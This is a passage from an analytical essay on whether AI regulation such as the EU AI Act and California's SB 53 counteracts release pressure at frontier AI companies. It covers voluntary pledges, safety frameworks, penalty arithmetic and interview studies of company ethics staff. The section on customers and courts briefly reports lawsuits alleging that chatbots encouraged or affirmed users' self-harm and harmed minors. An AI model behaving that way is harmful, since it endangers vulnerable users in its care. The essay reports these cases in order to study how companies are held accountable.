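# Does Outside Regulation Improve Safety Practice Inside AI Companies Under Pressure to Release Quickly?

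## What the question means and which rules are involved

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the body of law, mostly recent, that governs how companies build, test and release AI systems. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws mainly require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), to assess the risks of their own models, write down how they will manage those risks, act on what they wrote and show part of it to outsiders. The laws prescribe few technical measures for these companies.

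AI companies do safety work under pressure to release quickly. Testing, consultation and review take time, and a developer that ships a model in March instead of June gains three months of revenue. *Crowding out* happens when safety work loses time, staff or authority because revenue or a release date takes priority. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which examines what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes a common way this happens, in which a problem delays a project and managers make up the lost time by reducing the safety margin. For example, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and the submarine was later lost. These cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often crowding out happens in AI companies.

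To tell whether a rule counteracts crowding out, researchers have to compare what a company does under the rule with what it would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A developer that publishes thorough test results after a law takes effect may already have been publishing them, or planning to, since customers and staff also want products that work safely. Researchers can compare one company before and after a law, but AI models change a great deal over the same months. They can compare companies above and below a legal threshold, but only a handful are above it, and those differ from the rest in far more than their legal duties. They can also ask staff, who may credit the law with decisions that managers had already made.

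### Documents, practices and systems

A rule can lead a company to publish a document or change how it works, or it can make a system safer. Evidence of one of these effects is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot on 1 June, and a new law requires it to publish a risk assessment. In May an employee writes a forty-page assessment from tests that the engineers finished in March, and the company posts it on release day. The law has not changed the tests, the release date or the chatbot. If the company had instead added two weeks of testing for dangerous medical advice, its practice would have changed, but the chatbot would be no safer if the tests were too weak to find anything or if managers released it despite the results. Users would be better off only if the engineers found a fault and fixed it without creating a worse one.

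Illinois has written a version of this distinction into law with SB 315, which from 2028 will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, points out in its summary of the frontier laws that the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework (its policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does at each risk level). The auditor does not check whether the models are safe. The audit can therefore catch a company that ignores its own policy, but a company that follows a weak policy would pass.

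The improvement to look for inside a company is *reflexive safety practice*, in which a developer examines its own assumptions, methods and failures and changes what it builds as a result. The opposite is *symbolic compliance*, in which documents or procedures satisfy a rule on paper but don't change the developer's decisions.

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or live with its decisions help decide what it does. For a tool that ranks job applications, recruiters and applicants might work with the engineers to decide which information the tool may consider, which errors matter most and how a rejected applicant can challenge the result. They must join early to have any effect, because most of those choices are hard to reverse once a team has collected its data and trained a model. Participatory design requires more of a company than *stakeholder involvement*, which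 covers any consultation during development, even a survey whose results nobody has to act on. It is also an obvious candidate for crowding out, since it takes weeks at the start of a project and mostly benefits people who are not paying customers.

Iterative evaluation is testing that a company repeats through development and after release, using the results to change the system. Engineers test an early version, change the training data or the safeguards in response, and run the tests again to see whether the change worked and what else it affected. After release, failures that users report become new tests. A single test just before launch lacks this feedback loop and comes when a bad result is hardest to act on. Some current rules call for repeated evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out one accepted way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose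 models. According to METR, it generally calls for outside evaluation of each new frontier model and, for a developer's most capable models, again at least every six months.

### Why a duty of self-examination might produce learning

The idea that law can make an organisation examine itself is older than the AI industry. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner used contracts to contrast three kinds of law. Under formal law, a court asks only whether the parties validly agreed. Substantive law intervenes in the terms of the agreement. What Teubner called reflexive law evens out the parties' bargaining power and requires them to take account of effects on others, but leaves the terms to them. He considered labour law the clearest example, since it organises collective bargaining and sets its procedures without fixing wages.

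Teubner preferred this indirect method because he thought modern institutions had become too complex for legislators to steer by direct command, so that detailed rules either fail or damage what they regulate. For corporations, he proposed replacing state control with an "effective internal control structure" that would make them sensitive to the harm they cause outside. He acknowledged that this was a hypothesis in need of strong empirical testing, and that attempts to balance power from outside fail where inequalities of power and information are too entrenched. The second point is a serious concern for AI, because a developer knows far more about its model than any regulator or user. Erhard Blankenburg, in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, objected that historically new procedures had not replaced substantive regulation and had repeatedly brought more of it. If that pattern holds, a light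 duty of self-examination will accumulate detailed rules and paperwork over time.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, made the idea more practical. They argued that a regulator can intervene at three points in a company's work. It can prescribe the equipment or method, limit the outcome (such as a cap on pollution), or intervene at the planning stage by requiring the company to identify its hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct failures. This last approach is *management-based regulation*. American food-safety rules use it. A meat processor must find the points in its production line where contamination can occur, set a limit for each, and record what it does when a reading exceeds the limit.

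Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach was most justified where government has difficulty measuring outcomes and where companies differ or their technology changes quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because no regulator has an accepted way to measure how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe, and a prescribed safeguard could be out of date within months.

Their account of how learning happens is economic. A company may leave a risk unstudied because the study costs more than the company expects to gain from it. A law that forces the study removes that obstacle, and the company may then find improvements worth making for its own sake. To work out when this is enough, they modelled two decisions. The company first decides whether to plan, at a cost *Cp*, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff *M* that it learns only by planning. *E(M)* is the payoff it expects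 beforehand. The expected penalty for not planning is *P1*, and for planning but not following through, *P2*. The company therefore plans when *E(M)* − *Cp* is greater than −*P1*, and implements when *M* is greater than −*P2*. Without any penalties, four situations are possible:

| Expected gain from planning, *E(M)* − *Cp* | Payoff from implementing, *M* | What the law has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
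| Positive | Positive | Nothing: the company does the work anyway |
| Negative | Positive | Planning only |
| Positive | Negative | Implementation, with enough openness to check the plan |
| Negative | Negative | Planning and implementation |

This is the section's opening comparison in algebra. In the top row, a law can produce many documents and change nothing, because the company would have done the work anyway. Coglianese and Lazer thought the bottom row was probably the most common. Pressure to release pushes AI companies towards it, because time spent on assessment delays revenue, which raises *Cp*, and a safeguard that holds back a launch or a popular feature lowers *M*.

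Forcing companies to act on what they find can also discourage them from looking. In an example from the same paper, a company sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, so the study is worth up to $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator will make the company implement it at a cost of $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000. A company free to choose will not do the study. For AI the equivalent would be a developer that avoids testing for a dangerous capability because a positive result would oblige it to delay. A duty to fix problems therefore needs a duty to search for them, and a regulator able to recognise a poor search. Coglianese himself, writing with Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged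 the benefits of such laws too small and unreliable to make these laws the mainstay of environmental protection.

### How a rule could help, and how it could fail

The simplest way regulation can help is by setting a deadline. Project managers protect time for tasks that can stop a launch, and a law that requires a risk report at or before release makes the risk assessment one of those tasks. The team has to start early to benefit from that protected time, because an assessment begun the week before release is just paperwork.

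A legal duty also gives safety staff an argument for money. The head of a testing team who asks for ten more engineers normally competes with teams that promise revenue, but can now say that the company will break the law without the new hires. The strength of this argument depends on the penalty. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and the law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. If the law changes budgets, much of the pressure must come from the risk of repeated violations, lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation.

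Competition is another reason for a rule. A company that would like another month for testing may refuse to take it alone, because its rivals would use the month to take its customers. A minimum standard that binds all of them removes that objection, provided they believe that the regulator will enforce it and that it covers every serious rival.

Finally, disclosure lets people who are not bound by the release schedule check on a company. Once it has published what it will test and when it will hold back a model, researchers, journalists, investors and its own employees can compare what it does with what it promised.

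Each of these mechanisms can also produce symbolic compliance. Coglianese and Lazer warned that companies have reason to treat planning as a "paper exercise" when honest planning would commit them to costly measures. They also noted that regulators rely on a company's own expertise to find hazards that inspectors would miss, and that the company can leave those same hazards out of its plan without being caught. More staff and more meetings do not guarantee real compliance either. Kroll and colleagues argue that appointing a critic who lacks independence, information or influence over decisions can make a project appear scrutinised without reducing its risk. They give safety review without the power to veto a release as an example from AI companies.

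Compliance may even reduce the safety work it was meant to protect. The people best able to describe a model's risks to a regulator are often those who would otherwise be testing it, so if a company adds reporting duties without adding staff, they may have less time to test. This would affect small companies first, since they have no staff to spare.

A company can also change where or when it releases a product. The EU's duties apply to models and systems on the European market, so a developer can launch elsewhere first, or withhold a product from Europe, without changing it. Europeans are then less exposed to its risks, but the product is no safer. Where new duties exempt products already on sale, a company can release before the duties take effect, which the EU's revised timetable allows.

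### The laws and their dates

The dates below for frontier developers come from METR's summary, which it updated on 28 July 2026. The dates for *high-risk systems*, the AI Act's category for AI in listed sensitive areas, come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations of training compute, with some exceptions | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
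| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Hiring, credit and education, among others | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Safety components of products under existing EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
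| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, but the European AI Office, which supervises compliance, could not yet enforce them. Fines therefore cannot yet explain much of what developers changed. Developers made any changes that year because they expected enforcement, wanted to protect their reputation, or would have made them anyway.

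Much published guidance still gives the old start date, 2 August 2026, for the duties on high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the scoring of exams among these uses. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm CMS, delayed the duties. In its recitals, the European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which together threatened to raise compliance costs considerably. Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, had already applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. It also added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

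The postponement limits what anyone can learn so far from the high-risk part of the Act. No company has yet had to meet those duties, so changes at a maker of hiring or credit software can only reflect preparation. The Omnibus also clarified a grace period for systems already on sale. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to release before the cut-off and then leave the design alone, even if later testing suggests changing it.

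## Safety work under voluntary promises and release deadlines

Before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, frontier developers' safety work rested mostly on their own voluntary promises. Those years are the closest researchers can get to observing what companies do without regulation. The evidence is imperfect because companies could anticipate the AI Act and because ordinary negligence and consumer protection law applied throughout.

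### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models (have people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They also promised to invite outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and no way to check whether companies kept them.

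In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

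A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which the companies had promised to publish only under the commitment on public reporting. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how could therefore score zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, though some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no company meeting all three indicators, the average cannot exceed 21%.) Other scores overstate the companies' performance. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, largely because half the signatories made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

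The individual indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of capabilities also advertises the model. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the teams had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI did not, despite having the top overall score. Of the 30 indicators, the empowerment indicator comes closest to measuring crowding out.

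The study also does not show what the promises caused. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Large developers have more staff to write reports and might have published most of this without the promises.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published one about a year and a half later.

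The frameworks that companies did publish left them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper acknowledges that this is a hard standard for a young field, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

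### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. One tester told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a Longterm Wiki page that compiles such reports, compares more than six months of evaluation for GPT-4 in 2023 with less than a week for o3 in 2025. The first figure comes from OpenAI's documentation and the second from the newspaper, so they may not cover the same work. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

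That reply is plausible for some tests. A computer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, so a team that used to do this by hand can work to a shorter schedule without losing anything. Other tests are hard to shorten. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to help judge how dangerous its models' biological knowledge is, and found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Time has also limited government testers. When the American and British AI safety institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1, they wrote that they had worked in "a limited time period with finite resources" and that more of either could have widened their findings.

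In 2025, companies released several models without first publishing a system card, the report that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without one. According to Longterm Wiki, a six-page version followed three weeks later and a detailed report only in late June. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google said the March version was experimental. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, some weeks before its system card, and declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

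A late report is weaker evidence that deadlines crowd out safety work than a shortened test would be. Google may have finished its testing before March, in which case Gemini was as safe as it would have been with the report attached, and outsiders lost only the chance to check the work while it could still affect the release. Both companies replied that the model in question was not covered by the promise, but under a voluntary promise the company itself decides which models are covered.

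### Voluntary policy in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-documented case of a company revising its own promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy tied each level of dangerous capability to required safeguards. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

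Anthropic says the policy changed what its engineers built. To meet the standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, they developed classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company switched these safeguards on in May 2025. The voluntary policy thus forced safety work, as a legal duty is supposed to do. But a company can also change a standard it set for itself. The policy's public version history lists a change from the same month, which Anthropic called minor, that widened the group of insiders whose theft the security standard did not have to prevent (Anthropic, 2026).

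In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" in a report. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to *Business Insider*.

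The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds public safety goals that the company will grade itself on, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Anthropic therefore discloses more than before but has committed itself to less. In April 2026 it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, as it already could.

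People disagree about whether this broke a promise. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did break its commitments, and that some no longer trust any such pledge. The policy did contain the escape clause, so the charge of outright breach is hard to sustain. But the clause made the pledge weakest in the situation it seemed to be written for, when stopping would be expensive and rivals would carry on.

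The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers noted that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. Companies were therefore improving their published frameworks during the same period in which some weakened their pledges to pause.

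There are reasons to give the grades less weight. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, ranked last, but the ranking cannot show whether the AI Act works because the Act covers models sold in Europe wherever their developer is based.

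In 2026 the American government also began to intervene directly in releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The purely voluntary period is therefore ending in the United States too, although Congress has not yet passed any of the frontier AI bills before it.

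### How oversight loses authority

Most of these companies had safety teams, review boards and written principles throughout. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) tries to explain why such structures can matter so little. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that oversight exists formally but has little effect on decisions. This differs from symbolic compliance because the company may have set up the oversight sincerely, and the oversight may once have worked.

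He describes several ways this can happen. Reviewers may be able to advise on a launch but not delay it. A shorter schedule leaves them time to follow the procedure but not to think about the answer. Responsibility may be spread over engineering, legal, policy and product teams, so that nobody has to resolve an objection. The release date can take priority every time it conflicts with ethics, without anyone rejecting ethics.

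Frimpong, of SBS Swiss Business School, draws on four companies. He cites Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its later cuts to ethics teams, the departures of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI, and Meta's rapid release of its Llama models. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still concluded that its oversight was under strain. The Microsoft case suggests that the theory is too hard to contradict, since both open conflict and its absence seem to fit it.

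The evidence has other limits, most of which he states himself. He used only public documents, coded them alone and interviewed nobody, so he could not see how any particular decision was made. He also chose companies that had documented controversies and faced strong competition. The study has no comparison company under less pressure, so it cannot show that competition caused the loss of authority. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests specific remedies, such as minimum testing periods and a review body with the power to delay a launch.

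Regulation does not automatically supply either of these. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8, in an industry that regulators had supervised for decades. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

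### Two companies deciding whether to wait

Competition can produce this result even when every company would rather test thoroughly. Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar models, and each must choose between thorough testing and an early release. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company in arbitrary units, with A's value first.

| | B tests thoroughly | B releases early |
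|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases early** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies test, their products work, they share the market, and each gets 4. If A tests while B releases early, B takes A's customers and A gets nothing. A therefore does better by making the same choice it expects B to make. If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 3 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 2 by releasing early and 0 by testing. Both testing and both releasing early are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

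If A believes that B will test with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* from testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from releasing early. Testing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. This condition is harder to meet with more competitors. If A has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to test, the chance that all five test is only 59%. A then releases early if a single rival's early release would hurt it as much as B's would. A vague promise from a rival raises *p* only a little. A promise that outsiders can verify raises it more, as does a law that A expects the regulator to enforce against everyone.

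The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced rivals, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. If a rival they worry about does not sell in California or Europe, a law there cannot assure them that it will stop.

Companies in a worse position would make the same statements. If releasing early against a rival who tests were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would prefer to release early whatever the other did, and no assurance that the other would test could change that. Each would still lose nothing by announcing that it would stop if everyone else did. Only a penalty for early release would make a difference. A penalty of more than 1 unit would make testing the better reply to a rival who tests, and a penalty of more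 than 2 would make testing better whatever the rival does.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will release early when

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from the earlier release, *p* is now the probability of a penalty and *F* is its size.

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $960 million a week. If releasing a week earlier adds 1% of one week's revenue, the developer gains about $9.6 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter it, even if the fine were certain, because the state would have to prove ten separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for this company. That fine would deter it if the probability of paying exceeded about 0.64%.

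The second result depends heavily on the assumed gain, which nobody outside the company knows. If skipping four weeks of testing added 10% to four weeks' revenue, because customers who sign up first tend to stay, the gain would be about $385 million. The chance of being caught and fined the maximum would then have to exceed 26% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. Few regulators catch and fine a quarter of offenders at the maximum rate, so a turnover-based fine could fail to deter a company from skipping a month of testing even where it deters skipping a week.

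The formula uses revenue, although a company would count profit, and it omits reputation, lawsuits, customers who leave after a failure and staff who resign. It also omits orders to withdraw a model, which can cost far more than SB 53's fine. If our developer earned a fifth of its revenue from one model and had to take it down for four weeks, it would lose about $770 million. At that size, the expected loss from a 1.3% chance of such an order would exceed the $9.6 million gain. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department issued such an order in June 2026, suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its public release.

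More fundamentally, the formula treats the fine as a penalty for releasing early, which neither law forbids. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines when a company violates its own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that tests for three days under a framework promising "appropriate" testing may not have violated it. Such fines give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and larger fines would strengthen that reason. There is no direct evidence that this incentive explains the retreat from pause pledges. Anthropic did not give it as a reason, and the company meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

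### Whether customers and courts already reward safety

Companies arguably have enough reason to be careful without any of these laws. A bank will not keep paying for a chatbot that leaks account details or invents interest rates. Families have sued OpenAI and Google for wrongful death, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users took their own lives. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. This pressure has an advantage over management-based regulation because customers and courts respond to what a product did, so a company cannot satisfy them with a well-written framework. Damages can also grow with the harm, unlike a capped fine.

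The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice and suffer from. The bank can check whether a model gets interest rates right before buying it, but it cannot easily check whether the model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and it has little commercial reason to try. Courts can hold developers liable for some of that harm, but usually only after someone proves that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. This can take years, while developers replace their models within months. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth, and damages that a developer could never pay do not deter it.

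Changing liability law, instead of adding safety rules, could close some of these gaps. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing interest in strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had not been careless. He warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its sponsors evidently do not think existing law covers third parties well enough.

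## What studies of company AI teams say about regulation

A fine or a lawsuit changes how a company tests its models only if people inside the company act on the threat. Researchers have been interviewing these people since about 2019, especially staff who work on *responsible AI*, the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 of these studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that regulation, including regulation not yet in effect, helps these staff get money and colleagues for their work, but that many of them fear the work is turning into box-ticking.

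The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until no new papers turned up. They kept peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people in industry, and left out papers that only proposed or tested a tool. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that met the criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

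Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their jobs and asks questions as they work. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how people at a company argued over a budget, but they can't show that the company would have refused the money without the law, because the people interviewed have seen only what happened with the law in place.

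### From a legal duty to working time

Responsible-AI staff usually advise on products that other teams run. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to them, but product managers controlled the schedule and resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when it was too late to change much. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

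Formal procedures did not always give these staff more power. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One, an applied scientist, worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist joined a major project there three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

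Without a law to cite, ethics staff often have to argue from revenue. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by adding safeguards that slowed users down, but he never saw any. A legal duty makes the argument easier because a manager can see who might punish the company and roughly how much that would cost, while the harm that testing prevents isn't recorded anywhere.

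Ahlawat and colleagues found that preparing for regulation was the most effective argument for changing what product teams did. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) conducted 16 interviews at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, and nearly all participants gave legal compliance as a reason to prioritise responsible AI work. Every participant also named fear of bad press, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of the law from that of bad press.

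In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI rules and asked them about ethical issues and their plans to adopt AI. According to Copenhagen Business School's *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, information about regulation led managers to rate safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important, but made them less inclined to adopt AI. Because the assignment was random, the information must have caused the difference. But the managers were answering a questionnaire with no launch at stake, and most businesses that adopt AI do not train frontier models. The drop in planned adoption also suggests that some companies would respond to regulation by using less AI, which is different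 from making their AI safer.

Staff also need a law clear enough to cite. A social scientist told Ali and colleagues that unclear law and unsettled research made it hard to persuade a company that it had to do anything specific. Engineers who were offered fairness tools asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. Safety staff at frontier developers may face a similar difficulty if their company's own framework is vague about how much testing the company has committed to.

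Managers who accept the legal argument still have to fund the work. Deng and colleagues found that the argument is particularly effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had entire teams documenting models to comply with legislation, or reducing unfairness in their ad delivery.

Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups for *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022) and found that those with experience of privacy regulation were more likely to take costly steps to follow their ethical policies, such as dropping training data or turning down business. These steps go beyond expressing an opinion about ethics, but the finding is a correlation in what startups reported about themselves, and those that had dealt with privacy law may have been more cautious to begin with.

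Other evidence suggests that companies often accept a legal duty without funding the work it requires. Deng and colleagues report that in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. They cite a study of AI in human resources by Park and colleagues (2022) both for this point and as evidence that regulation is a powerful way to secure investment. Both claims can be true if a company agrees to a requirement but gives nobody the time to carry it out.

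*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) describes a similar gap among 15 practitioners preparing for the EU AI Act. They considered the Act highly important, but most of their organisations were at an early stage and relied on manual checklists. Seven of the 15 spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The sample is small, so this is limited evidence, and companies may spend more time once the Act's high-risk duties apply.

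Even a well-funded team makes a product safer only if its findings change the product. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement doesn't interfere with anyone's launch. One team got its fairness metric into the company's standard system for testing product changes, but struggled to get people to act on the results. Ethics staff had more influence at companies with mature release reviews, where product teams had to make essential changes before release but could put off slower ones.

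Many participants had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. This weakens the interview evidence in general, because ethics staff can describe the arguments they won but often can't see what happened next. Suppose a legal argument persuades managers 80% of the time, persuaded managers fund the work half the time, and funded work changes the product half the time. The law would then change one product in five, although nearly everyone interviewed could truthfully report that legal arguments persuade managers.

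### Work that no law requires

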